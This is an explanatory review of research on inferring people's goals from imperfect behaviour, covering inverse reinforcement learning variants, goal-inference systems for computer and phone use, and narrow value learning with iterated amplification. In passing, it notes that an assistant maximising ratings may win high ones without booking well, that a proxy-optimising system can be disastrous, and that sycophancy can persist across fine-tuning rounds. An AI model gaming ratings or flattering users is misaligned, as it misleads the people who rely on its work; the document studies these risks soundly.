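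Adding a new person shrinks the set exactly when a reward function still in it would give that person a loss above their limit. This condition does not establish whether the set closes in on the right answer. The paper measures the remaining error as the largest loss that truly optimal behaviour could have under any reward function still in the set, and proves two bounds on that error.

The first bound is the distance between optimal behaviour and the closest mixture of the observed people's behaviour, plus that mixture's average limit. It is useful only if some mixture is nearly optimal. For Ann and Ben, the bound is 1.1, which is uninformative because losses can't exceed 1.

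The second condition doesn't require anyone to act near-optimally. For each reward function that would assign optimal behaviour a loss above δ, there must be a person whose behaviour rules it out. That person's limit must be within δ of their actual loss under some correct reward function, and they must fall further behind optimal behaviour under the wrong function than under the correct one. The remaining error is then at most δ. Ann and Ben can't meet this condition for any δ below 0.2, because their behaviour doesn't rule out the reversed reward function.

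If every limit on loss is above zero, some error in the inferred reward function always remains. This is because a reward function that is almost the same everywhere gives nobody a large loss, so it can't be ruled out, whichever outcomes it slightly favors.

In the paper's experiments, simulated people crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, and each person knew only one shortcut. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, the loss assigned to optimal behaviour fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In another experiment, five simulated people each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned from their answers. When trained on all five people's answers, the model preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

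The main drawback is that someone has to supply the limits. If they are too low, they exclude the true reward function. With limits of zero for both Ann and Ben, only reward functions that are indifferent between morning and afternoon would remain. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results, which makes ε another setting of the algorithm.

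### A person who is still learning

A fixed limit suits someone whose habits have settled, but for someone still learning what works, Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead limit how fast the losses add up. They define *regret* as the total reward a person has lost by not always taking the best action, and assume that the average regret per action shrinks towards zero. For example, if total regret after T bookings is at most √T, the average is at most 0.1 after 100 bookings and 0.01 after 10,000.

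The observer can then find good actions by guessing that whatever the person did last time is best. Because these guesses are the person's own choices one step late, the observer's regret is at most 1 more than the person's if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With several states, the observer applies the rule separately in each, and the extra regret is at most the number of states. For the trillion possible calendars in a working week, this bound is too large to be useful unless the observer groups similar calendars together.

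Such a person may reveal only their best action, not how much worse the others are. Suppose they book Tuesday at 3pm from the first day and never change. They have no regret if 3pm is worth 1 and the other two slots are worth 0, but they also have none if all three slots are worth 1/3. Because they never take the other slots, their bookings fit both reward functions, and any estimate is at least 0.41 away from one of the two in straight-line distance, however many bookings follow.

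A person who is converging on Boltzmann rationality does keep taking them, and takes the worse ones less often. The observer can work backwards from the frequencies:

estimated reward = (1/β) · log(share of bookings) + constant

Suppose someone with goal E picks slots at random for their first 20 bookings and then makes Boltzmann choices with β = 1. For them, Tuesday at 9am is actually 2 points better than Thursday. Using the expected share of bookings in each slot, the observer would estimate a difference of 1.71 after 200 bookings and 1.97 after 2,000. The estimate improves because the random bookings become a smaller part of the record as it grows.

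This requires knowing β, and the guarantee holds only after the person has taken every action at least once. The guarantee is also weaker when the rarest action is rarer. With β = 5, the same person would book Thursday about once in 22,000 bookings, so the observer would learn a careless person's full reward function much sooner than a careful person's.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that stronger guarantees exist for Boltzmann learners, one for a single repeated choice and one for many states. In both, the observer's error would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Boltzmann policies that the estimated and true reward functions produce. The total error would grow only in proportion to β√T, times a factor for the number of actions and, in the second case, states. Neither bound would get worse when some action is rare. A proof would also provide a guarantee of finding good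 actions, which is still an open problem for these learners. The paper also leaves open whether its existing bounds are tight, and what an observer could gain by influencing the person's actions as well as watching them.

They concede that Boltzmann rationality doesn't describe limited thinking. To make mistakes in exactly the proportions it predicts, a person would have to know the exact value of every option.

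### A person who plans a few steps and then replans

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models the person's planning process. In this model, the person searches for a way to reach a goal, guided by a rough sense of how far away it is, and stops after considering a limited number of possibilities. This limit varies from one search to the next. They then carry out the partial plan they have, and plan again only when it runs out or something unexpected happens.

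The observer inverts this process with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After each action, it extends any plan that has run out, gives more weight to guesses that fit what the person did, and replaces poor guesses with copies of better ones. It can also bring back a goal it had dropped. Unlike Bayesian IRL, it doesn't have to work out the best action in every state for every goal.

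The difference from Boltzmann rationality is clearest when a plan fails. In the game Doors, Keys & Gems, a player crosses a maze to collect one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. A short-sighted player may use their only key on the first of two doors and then be stuck at the second. A Boltzmann observer assumes that anyone who wanted that gem would have foreseen the problem, so it treats the failure as evidence that the player wanted something else. SIPS can infer that the player wanted the gem but didn't plan far enough ahead.

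In a pilot study, eight people judged the player's goal in ten recordings, six of which showed failed or inefficient plans. SIPS's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. In one recording, the player picked up a key, walked on, and then turned back for a second key. The human judges and SIPS inferred that the player wanted the blue gem. Bayesian IRL still rated the yellow one more likely, because under Boltzmann noise a player who walks back could just be correcting an earlier mistake.

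The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a recording. The third method also used Bayesian IRL, but it had the complete recordings in advance, so it could concentrate on the states that mattered.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance access | Seconds per step, SIPS and Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
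| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% | 2.6 and 0.2 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.9 and 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% | 4.2 and 64 |
| Detecting computer intrusions | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28 and 1,069 |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did badly on the larger tasks mainly because its calculations hadn't converged. With advance access, it was more accurate than SIPS at this stage, so these results support SIPS's speed more than its model of people. The inefficient recordings also came from the planning model that SIPS assumes. On recordings of five real people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% in the spelling game. When simulated players used a much cruder sense of distance than SIPS assumes, its accuracy in the spelling game fell to 43%.

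*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two further kinds of mistake: unintended actions, and temporary confusion about the goal, as when someone trying to spell "pear" stacks the letters "paer". In the gem game, its model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people. When a player became stuck after opening the first door to the red gem, both the people and the model still identified red as the goal. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the player could still reach. For recordings that contained only unintended actions, simpler models did slightly better.

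SIPS needs a finite list of goals and treats them as final, although people pursue endlessly many goals and most of these are steps toward other goals. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, addressed the first limit using a spelling game with hundreds of possible words. Their method proposes likely words from the block combinations observed so far, then checks only those by inverse planning. It was about as accurate as checking every word and used much less computation. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a goal as a short computer program, which can include subgoals and the order in which to reach them. For a narrow assistant, these subgoals and their order may matter more than the final goal, since it is supposed to learn near-term purposes such as "clear Tuesday morning, then write".

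How far people look ahead also depends on the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, learned one reward function together with a planning depth that varies by state. For 52 people crossing a simulated road, their method predicted 64.7% of actions correctly, compared with 54.9% for a standard method. For 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, it predicted 71.8% correctly, compared with 62.9%. These figures measure how well the method predicts actions, not how well it infers goals.

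### A person who knows they are being helped

The discussion so far has assumed that people act as if nobody were watching. Someone who has switched on a calendar assistant knows that it is learning from them, and may book appointments differently as a result.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes inferring a person's goals as a game between the person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on goals that only the person knows. So a robot that sees someone wanting coffee in the morning learns to bring them coffee, rather than to want coffee for itself. The game gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn and ask questions.

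Their main example shows why a good teacher might not just do the task well. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees the choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51.

| What the person makes | Reward for their own items | What the robot then makes | Reward for the robot's items |
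|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

Someone only doing the task would make two staples. A teacher who instead makes one of each gives up 0.02 in reward but gains 4.1, because the robot learns that the two items are nearly equal in value. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption that they are demonstrating the task as well as possible.

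They also simulated people steering a robot around a grid, with 500 random reward functions. An expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teacher also visited other good areas, and the robot performed better on its own afterwards.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) solved the game for people who teach with Boltzmann noise. In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to work out which of four recipes a person was making. In a simpler case with two recipes, the person waited instead of adding spinach, and the robot inferred that they wanted soup, since someone who wanted salad would have added it. With β = 5, the pair finished the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the robot used standard IRL and the person ignored what the robot was learning. With β = 1, the figures were 29% and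 24%.

This success depends on both sides sharing a convention. Fisac and colleagues point out that a person who presses a blue button could be asking for a blue object or, if both sides expect it, a red one. Likewise, a calendar user who colours a morning red could mean that nobody may book it or that its meetings can be moved.

### Mistaking someone doing the task for a teacher

An assistant usually can't tell whether a booking is meant to teach it something. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 that the person accepts morning meetings. Someone who accepts them and is only booking a meeting picks the morning half the time, but someone who accepts them and is teaching the assistant always picks the morning, to show that mornings are fine. If the person books an afternoon, an assistant that expects no teaching gives a probability of 0.67 that mornings are unacceptable, while one that expects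 teaching is certain of it.

If the person is a teacher, the first observer is wrong only in being too cautious, and five afternoon bookings raise its estimate to 0.97. The second observer is wrong if the person was only booking a meeting, and it may then have permanently ruled out something the person is happy with.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this holds for any task in which both sides share the same reward. They call a person who just does the task *literal*, and use the same word for an observer that expects this. Average results can't get better from one line of this list to the next:

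1. A teacher with an observer that expects teaching
2. A teacher with a literal observer
3. A literal person with a literal observer
4. A literal person with an observer that expects teaching

When the person is teaching, an observer who expects teaching does at least as well as a literal observer, because that observer's response is the best one to a teacher. A literal observer does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher acts to help a literal observer. When the person is literal, a literal observer does at least as well as one who expects teaching, because the literal observer's response is the best one to a literal person. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher is therefore at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for a literal person. The proof assumes that attempts to teach a literal observer never backfire.

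Milli and Dragan also tested this with data from 60 people who moved around a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or penalised. Some knew that another person would learn from their route. When people were only doing the task, the literal observer inferred the tile values more accurately than the observer that assumes people are teaching. It was also slightly more accurate when people were trying to teach, but that difference was within the margin of error.

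One reason is that people don't all teach the way the model assumes. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the observer that assumes teaching fell to 90%, which explains only part of the gap. A model that allowed for the mixture predicted people's routes much better but didn't improve the inferences. Milli and Dragan give a small example in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, yet is worse at identifying its causes.

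The literal reading seems the better default for a calendar assistant, even during a setup period when the user is deliberately teaching it. The high success rate in the simulated kitchen came from people who taught exactly as the robot expected.

### What the designer has to know first

Each of these assumptions replaces "roughly optimal" with something else that the designer has to know.

| Assumption about the person | What the designer supplies | What the observer can learn |
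|---|---|---|
| Their loss stays below a limit | The limit, and often a policy known to be bad | A set of reward functions |
| Their average regret vanishes | Grounds for thinking that they keep improving | The best action in each state |
| They converge on Boltzmann rationality | The same, plus β | Differences in reward |
| They plan briefly and replan | A list of goals, the effects of actions, and how the person searches | Probabilities for goals and partial plans |
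| They are teaching | Whether they are, and by what convention | The goal, from fewer actions |

All of these are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so none of them escapes the impossibility argument.

These assumptions also differ in how well they handle a person who clicks on 9am out of habit. That person's average regret never falls to zero. An observer that expected them to converge on Boltzmann rationality would rank 9am first, because they book that slot most often. A single booking involves almost no planning, so a planning model would have to treat the habit as random slips. An observer that expected the person to teach it their goals would do worst, because it would interpret every habitual click as a deliberate message.

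Only the limit on loss accounts for the habit, and only if the designer sets it between 0.2 and 0.3. The designer could also measure this limit with the test bookings suggested earlier, in which the person knows the aim. But if the person takes more care during the test than on an ordinary evening, the measured limit may be too low for ordinary use.

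## How well do current systems infer immediate goals from real behaviour?

Most of the tests described so far used simulated people, grid worlds or short puzzles. Since 2025, researchers have also tried to infer goals from what people do on their own computers and phones, and from real players building houses in Minecraft. Most of these systems give a language model a record of actions and prompt it to infer the person's goal, without working out what an optimal person would do. They rely on what the language model has learned about how people behave, so there is no β to inspect or adjust.

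### Planning, or asking a language model

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) kept the planning and used the shared-reward game from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In a simplified Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

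There are too many possible goals to apply Bayes' rule to each one, so a neural network instead learns to predict which type of block belongs in each location and what the person will do next. A tree search, which tries out possible sequences of moves, uses these predictions to choose the assistant's moves. The network learned by helping a simulated person who also used tree search, but favoured moves that real players tend to make. Once trained, the assistant did equally well without the search, which it needed only for learning.

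With the simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. Real players then built the same house alone and with each of three helpers, whose helpfulness they rated on a five-point scale. The assistant averaged 3.1, a program fine-tuned to imitate a human helper 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the player broke one block, it removed the others at that height.

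Everyday computer use has no fixed list of objects and actions, so *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) leaves the whole inference to language models. Its system turns emails or screenshots into statements about the user, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. For example, after seeing a wedding invitation, it gave a confidence of 1.0 that the user was invited and 0.4 that they needed to buy or rent a suit. When new evidence arrives, the system retrieves related statements and rewrites them. It never calculates how likely the user's actions would be under different goals.

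A language model can use its expectations about people to allow for lapses. While one of the researchers was writing a paper, the system saw them switching between the document and ice cream recipes, and concluded that the recipes were a regular distraction. The researcher agreed. A Boltzmann observer would have counted each visit as evidence that the researcher wanted the recipes more than the paper. However, this is a single example chosen by the researchers, and the same expectations could lead a model to mistake a deliberate break for a distraction.

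*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) uses prompts that allow for people's mistakes. The prompts tell a language model to read a session backward from the end, because later outcomes help to explain earlier clicks, and to group failed attempts with the operation the person was trying to complete. If someone fails to book a room and then succeeds, both attempts count towards the same goal. Reading backward is riskier when the person never gets what they wanted, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of someone who walks to a closed café.

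### How often the answers are right

Eighteen people ran Shaikh and colleagues' system on their last 200 emails and judged 76% of its statements about them to be correct. A stripped-down version that considered each email separately scored 74%. Five other people let the full system monitor their screens for five days and judged 79% of its statements correct. The statements covered facts such as a person's employer or field of research as well as goals, so these figures don't measure accuracy about goals alone.

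The system's errors about one participant came from a phishing email, which it treated as evidence of the participant's own interests. A system that learned only from the participant's actions would have avoided this mistake, since receiving an email isn't an action.

The system's confidences were less useful than its accuracy suggests. The researchers scored them by the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with a correct statement counted as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, so lower scores are better. The system scored 0.17 on emails and 0.28 on screenshots. Giving every screenshot statement a confidence of 0.79 would have scored about 0.17, and a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. The researchers note that most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer for an assistant than too much.

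*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested near-term goals more directly. Ninety people used their phones as usual, and whenever they switched apps, a dialog box asked what they intended to do. A typical answer might be to order a latte without ice. The system uses two models, neither of which computes optimal behaviour. The first describes each tap and its apparent purpose, and the second, a language model, divides these descriptions into segments and names the intention behind each segment.

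After fine-tuning, the best models found every boundary between intentions, but they only had to notice when the app changed, because the recorder started a new intention at every app switch and the descriptions name the app. The same rule also splits goals that involve several apps, such as reading a colleague's message and then opening the calendar to book the meeting they asked for.

Naming the intentions was harder. The best model's descriptions scored an average of 0.50 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to what people had typed, which doesn't mean that half of them were right. Yan and colleagues examined 100 correctly divided records and found that most of the low-scoring descriptions were too general or left out details, rather than being wrong. An assistant may still need those details, since "order a coffee" omits the preferences in "order a latte without ice".

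Performance also fell for people whose records weren't in the training data. One fine-tuned model's similarity score dropped from 0.47 to 0.32, and another's from 0.49 to 0.45. The best model without fine-tuning, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored only 0.32 for people in the training data and 0.31 for new people. But that model dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

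The researchers also had the system predict a person's next intention and carry it out. It completed the right task 22.7% of the time. Even when given the true intention, it succeeded only 47.6% of the time. When it acted only on the 14% of predictions it was most confident in, its success rate rose to 34.6%.

Inferring earlier goals helped predict the next one. One fine-tuned model predicted the right category for the next intention 50% of the time from a list of past intentions, but only 8.5% of the time from descriptions of individual actions. This favours inferring goals over extrapolating from actions, although the lists of actions were very long, which may have been too much for a small model.

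### When one action could serve several goals

Someone who highlights a technical term might want a definition, a comparison with other terms or the history of the idea. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IntPro*, trained small language models to judge whether the current context is enough and, if not, to look up what the same person wanted in similar situations. The best model picked the correct reason for a highlight from 12 options 51% of the time. It reached 70% on intentions in scripted dialogue and 80% on people's reasons for posting on the social network Weibo.

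On Weibo, personal history raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, without fine-tuning, from 46% to 68%, but a score that gives rare and common intentions equal weight rose only from about 42% to 44%. The history may mostly have shown the model what people usually want. That is useful in ordinary cases, but it doesn't help an assistant notice when someone has a different purpose.

In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) argue that more data or better models can't always settle which goal an action serves. In their example, a person checks whether they can afford to move to another city and messages their partner about schools there. The person may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a community where they no longer feel they belong. If both goals lead to the same searches and messages, recording more of them won't reveal which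 goal the person has. This is the earlier problem of several reward functions fitting the same behaviour, except that the evidence needed to distinguish them may be in the person's circumstances and never appear on a screen.

An observer that decides alone would have to impose one of these interpretations. Asking people to state all their goals at the start would miss the ones they haven't yet put into words. Their system, Tempo, therefore proposes goals for the person to correct. It uses Gemini 3 Flash to turn screenshots into four levels of description, each built from the one below:

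| Level | What it describes | Example from one of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Something that happens on screen, with no claim about why | Searching for news of a footballer's retirement |
| Action | Consecutive operations with one purpose | Following up a chat about football by reading about the player |
| Activity | Recurring actions with a shared motive | Coping with homesickness through food, news, music and family messages |
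| Striving | A long-term pursuit behind several activities | Keeping up family and cultural ties while living abroad |

Actions are closest to the near-term goals of narrow IRL, while strivings are closer to what an ambitious system would learn. The person also answers 12 questions about their roles, routines, pressures and priorities before Tempo starts observing them. Tempo doesn't calculate which actions would best serve a goal at any level.

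Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated the strivings it had inferred, before making any corrections. The average accuracy rating was 1.25 on a scale from −3 to +3, and 80% of strivings got at least 1. That share was 79% both in a version without the person's answers to the questions and in a version without either those answers or the intermediate levels. The accuracy ratings therefore don't show that the answers or the intermediate levels helped.

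On another rating, 87% of strivings matched the person's priorities when the system had their answers, compared with 73% when it did not. The intermediate levels helped the set of strivings reflect what mattered to people and not just what they happened to do. On that question, the version with levels but no answers averaged 0.79, compared with 0.07 for the version with neither. The answers sometimes misled the system, and one participant had to point out that they were not moving into software engineering.

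Participants didn't separately rate the accuracy of the inferred actions and activities, so the study provides little evidence about near-term goals. Sapkota and colleagues also warn that people readily accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves, and several participants accepted strivings without checking the evidence. Being watched also changed how some people behaved, with one working harder than usual and another blocking WhatsApp. In such cases, the system may infer the goals people want to be seen pursuing.

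People could add information the screen didn't show by rewriting, moving, merging or removing Tempo's conclusions. Tempo treats these edits as constraints on later inferences. For example, it misinterpreted one researcher's messages about ethics approval and a paper as efforts to build a professional network. When the researcher removed that activity, Tempo reassigned the messages to research and merged two strivings. The researcher didn't have to search through hundreds of screenshots to find the ones Tempo had misinterpreted.

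The four levels made errors easier to trace. With them, 93% of participants felt they could see well enough how the system had reached its conclusions, compared with 43% when they saw only strivings and screenshots. But each person had only one editing session, and the study didn't test whether corrections made later inferences more accurate. One participant could tell that a striving was wrong but didn't know what should replace it, and wanted options to choose from. This should happen less often with near-term goals, since people usually know what they were trying to do, such as book a particular meeting.

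### What people use besides actions

People use more than the sequence of actions to infer each other's goals. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, studied this with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a maze. The 95 people in their analysis first solved puzzles themselves, then judged which of two positions another player was trying to push a box to. The researchers varied the player's moves, how long the player paused, and whether each position was reachable.

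The player's actions influenced people's judgements most. In one set of puzzles, people who had seen no moves gave the reachable goal an average confidence of 0.56. This rose to 0.81 when the player moved towards it and fell to 0.24 when the player moved towards the unreachable one. So people readily inferred that someone was trying to reach an unreachable goal. Many goal-recognition programs can't infer this because they rule out unreachable goals from the start. A calendar assistant with the same limitation would not recognise that someone was trying to book a room that was already full.

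Pauses mattered less. When one goal was easy to reach, confidence in it rose from 0.69 to 0.86 if the player moved quickly, but only to 0.75 after a long pause. Pausing made almost no difference in puzzles where the player might have paused to choose between two routes. Whether a goal was reachable mattered mainly before the player had taken any informative action, and a simple preference for easier goals explained most of that effect.

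Zhang and colleagues then compared these judgements with several Bayesian models. Models that assumed a player who plans step by step, with limited foresight, fitted the judgements much better than those that assumed a complete plan from the start. The comparison somewhat favoured the step-by-step models, because the researchers had designed two of the three types of puzzle so that a model assuming a complete plan could not infer the goal from the moves. But the participants' own play also suggested step-by-step planning, since they took about 15 steps on average before realising that an impossible puzzle had no solution.

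This supports modelling people as limited planners, at least in puzzles. It doesn't show how often people judge goals correctly, because the researchers designed the moves that people judged instead of recording players with known goals.

### Which results test the optimality assumption?

A good test needs a goal that the researchers know independently, and people who sometimes pursue it badly. The Minecraft study comes closest, because the researchers knew the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared several models of how the builders chose their moves. The probabilities below come from the paper's prediction scores for people building alone, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

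| Model of the player | Typical probability given to the player's real move | House completed after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to build well, with some randomness | 1 in 200,000 | 96% |
| Trained to build well, using tree search | 1 in 940 | 97% |
| Imitates recorded players | 15% | 17% |
| Imitates recorded players, using tree search | 14% | 44% |
| Real players | | 42% |

The first model approximates Boltzmann rationality, yet it was by far the worst at predicting what people did. Some of its wrong predictions may have arisen because it settled on one of many equally good orders in which to build a house, rather than because people made mistakes. But the real players were also far slower than either near-optimal model. The model that combined imitation with planning predicted their moves well and built at about their speed. It also generally produced the assistants that worked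 best with other simulated players.

So "roughly optimal" was a poor description of how these people built, even though each had a clear goal and could see the blueprint. The comparison doesn't show that an observer assuming near-optimal play would infer the wrong house, because such an observer might still recognise a misplaced window even if it had predicted almost none of the moves. The researchers also didn't separately measure how well the assistant inferred the goal after a player's mistakes.

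The other studies say less about the assumption:

| Behaviour observed | What counts as a correct answer | What it shows about people who err |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and screenshots | The person agrees with a statement | Isolated examples, such as the ice cream recipes |
| A week of computer use | The person recognises a striving | No separate test |
| Phone actions | The description resembles what the person typed | No separate test |
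| Highlights, dialogue and posts | The answer matches a fixed label | No separate test |
| Sokoban moves | The model agrees with human judges | People will infer a goal that can't be reached |

A system's inference can agree with a label whether the person acted well or badly. Given Christiano's rule about corrections, the person's own judgement is a better standard for a narrow assistant, but it has to be about a particular choice. Someone can confirm that they value their career without noticing that the system has misread what they were doing at three o'clock.

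Some newer data could support a better test. *GUIDE* (2026), a benchmark for software assistants, takes its labels mainly from what people said aloud as they worked, then asks models to infer their intentions from the video alone. The phone users typed their intentions as they opened each app, so if someone meant to book a free slot but double-booked themselves, the label would still give the original aim. Researchers could compare an observer's accuracy on sessions where people achieved their stated aims with its accuracy on sessions where they didn't. A large drop in the second group would mean the observer was mistaking what happened for what the person wanted.

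## What is gained and lost by learning only near-term goals?

An assistant that uses narrow IRL learns only what people are trying to do now, so it stays close to what they already do. This reduces the damage from a wrong inference, but it also limits how much better than a person the assistant can be, even if it always infers the right goal.

Cotra introduced the method as one side of this trade-off, with broad methods on the other. In broad methods, a system gets occasional rewards for the eventual consequences of its actions, or infers people's deep long-term values and pursues them. Such a system can discover strategies that no human has thought of. But nobody can write down everything people care about, so in practice the system pursues a proxy, and the outcome that scores best on an almost correct proxy can still be disastrous. Imitation, narrow IRL and narrow reinforcement learning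 keep a system within the range of known human behaviour. According to Cotra, this reduces the risk significantly but not completely, and severely limits what the system can do.

Christiano made the same connection in *Act based agents*, arguing that systems of this kind have only as much foresight as their users, and that in some sense this is why they are robust. A system needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that killing its user wouldn't help the user get anything they want. If its picture of the user is roughly right, it will also ask questions and avoid manipulation, so it can correct its remaining mistakes later. This argument works better for large errors than for small ones, because an assistant that has confidently mistaken a habit for a goal has no particular reason to ask about it.

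It is also unclear how narrow a goal has to be. A chess player's goals may range from castling, to keeping a bishop, to winning the game, to earning respect for their research team, to living a fulfilling life. Christiano didn't know how broad a goal could get before it became infeasible to learn or errors in learning it became harmful.

### Copying, planning and rating

Cotra considered imitation generally the narrowest and least risky of the narrow methods. Narrow IRL allows more freedom, because a system that has inferred a goal can look for better ways to reach it, but it depends more on having inferred the right goal. For example, the person who clicks on Tuesday at 9am out of habit in 40% of bookings actually wants to avoid clashes. That goal gives 9am a score of 0 and the other two slots a score of 2.

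| How the assistant books | Average score under the true goal |
|---|---|
| Copies the person | 1.2 |
| Plans perfectly to avoid clashes (the right goal) | 2 |
| Plans perfectly to meet early (the wrong goal) | 0 |

On average, planning beats copying only if the assistant has more than a 60% chance of inferring the right goal. Planning can also lead to worse mistakes than copying when new options appear. If a slot opens at 6am, an assistant planning for early meetings will take it, while one that copies won't, because it has no record of the person booking at that hour.

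Narrow reinforcement learning, in which the person rates the assistant's choices, allows still more freedom. As Shah notes in *What is narrow value learning?*, a supervisor can often judge behaviour that they couldn't produce themselves. Learning from ratings also works better than learning from actions when the person makes certain mistakes. Suppose the person overlooks the clash at 9am 40% of the time and gives that booking a 2 by mistake. The average rating for 9am is 0.8, still well below 2, so the assistant learns to avoid it. However, the person has to rate many bookings, and an assistant that maximises ratings may find ways to get high ones without booking well.

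IRL could exceed human ability by keeping the rational part of a person's decisions and replacing the rest with better planning. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano found this intuitively appealing, but thought it remained to be seen whether it could work. He suggested combining goal inference with approval. A system that seeks a person's approval could use IRL to predict what they would approve of, while treating the inferred reward function as an approximation. It could then depart from that function whenever it predicted that the person would object to the results, a check that narrow IRL alone lacks.

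### Iterated distillation and amplification

Christiano's scheme, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is meant to build very capable systems out of narrow training steps. Cotra describes it using a personal assistant:

1. A person trains a first assistant with a narrow method. Cotra assumes that this assistant becomes nearly as capable as a human, and it can also run faster and in many copies.
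2. The person delegates parts of a harder task to the copies. One finds a time for a client's recurring meetings, another orders the client's lunch, and another balances the client's budget. The person combines the results. This is *amplification*.
3. A narrow method trains a second assistant to reproduce quickly what the person and the copies do slowly. This is *distillation*.
4. The person now works with copies of the second assistant, and this team trains a third. The process repeats.

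Cotra compares IDA to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Its neural network suggested moves, a tree search used them to find better ones, and the network then learned to predict the search's choices. In IDA, a person's decisions about what to delegate take the place of the search.

*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* explains that each round helps only if amplification adds more ability than distillation loses. Both steps must also preserve alignment. Cotra hoped that amplification would preserve it, since every copy still makes each decision as a human assistant would.

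Narrow IRL is one candidate for distillation. The observer would watch the person working with copies of the assistant, infer the goal of each decision, and train the next assistant to plan for that goal. In a comment on the same summary, Christiano wrote that he favoured another candidate, "maximizing the overseer's approval". Narrow IRL would require the whole team to act roughly optimally. The team may make fewer mistakes than the person alone, but the assistants can also introduce new ones.

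### How a habit could pass from one round to the next

Suppose the first assistant learns from the person with the 9am habit. If it copies them, it books 9am 40% of the time. Suppose it instead infers whether the person wants to meet early or avoid clashes, assuming Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. Given a long record, it concludes that they want to meet early and books 9am every time.

In the next round, this assistant makes the bookings. The person catches some of the clashes and moves each of those meetings at random to one of the two clear slots. A second assistant learns from the resulting calendar, and a third learns in the same way from the second. This table shows how often each assistant books 9am.

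| Clashes the person catches | Copying: first, second, third assistant | Inferring a goal: first, second, third assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40%, 40%, 40% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Half | 40%, 20%, 10% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| 80% | 40%, 8%, 1.6% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

Any checking reduces the error with copying, but with goal inference it makes no difference until the person catches about two-thirds of the clashes. Below that level, each new assistant infers the wrong goal again, even if the person corrected half of the previous one's bookings. Above it, the second assistant makes no mistakes, which copying never quite achieves. An observer that saw the corrections as well as the final calendar would do better, because moving a meeting away from 9am is strong evidence against wanting to meet early. But the habit could also affect the checking if the person tends to approve the assistant's first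 suggestion.

Experiments with language models give some support to the entries in the copying column. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When the new model just learned to produce similar text, the trait usually persisted or faded. It grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents.

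Traits did grow reliably when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model in every round. But no model in these experiments inferred goals from actions, and no person checked the output between rounds. Restarting also wouldn't help in the calendar example, because each assistant already starts fresh and picks up the error from the bookings.

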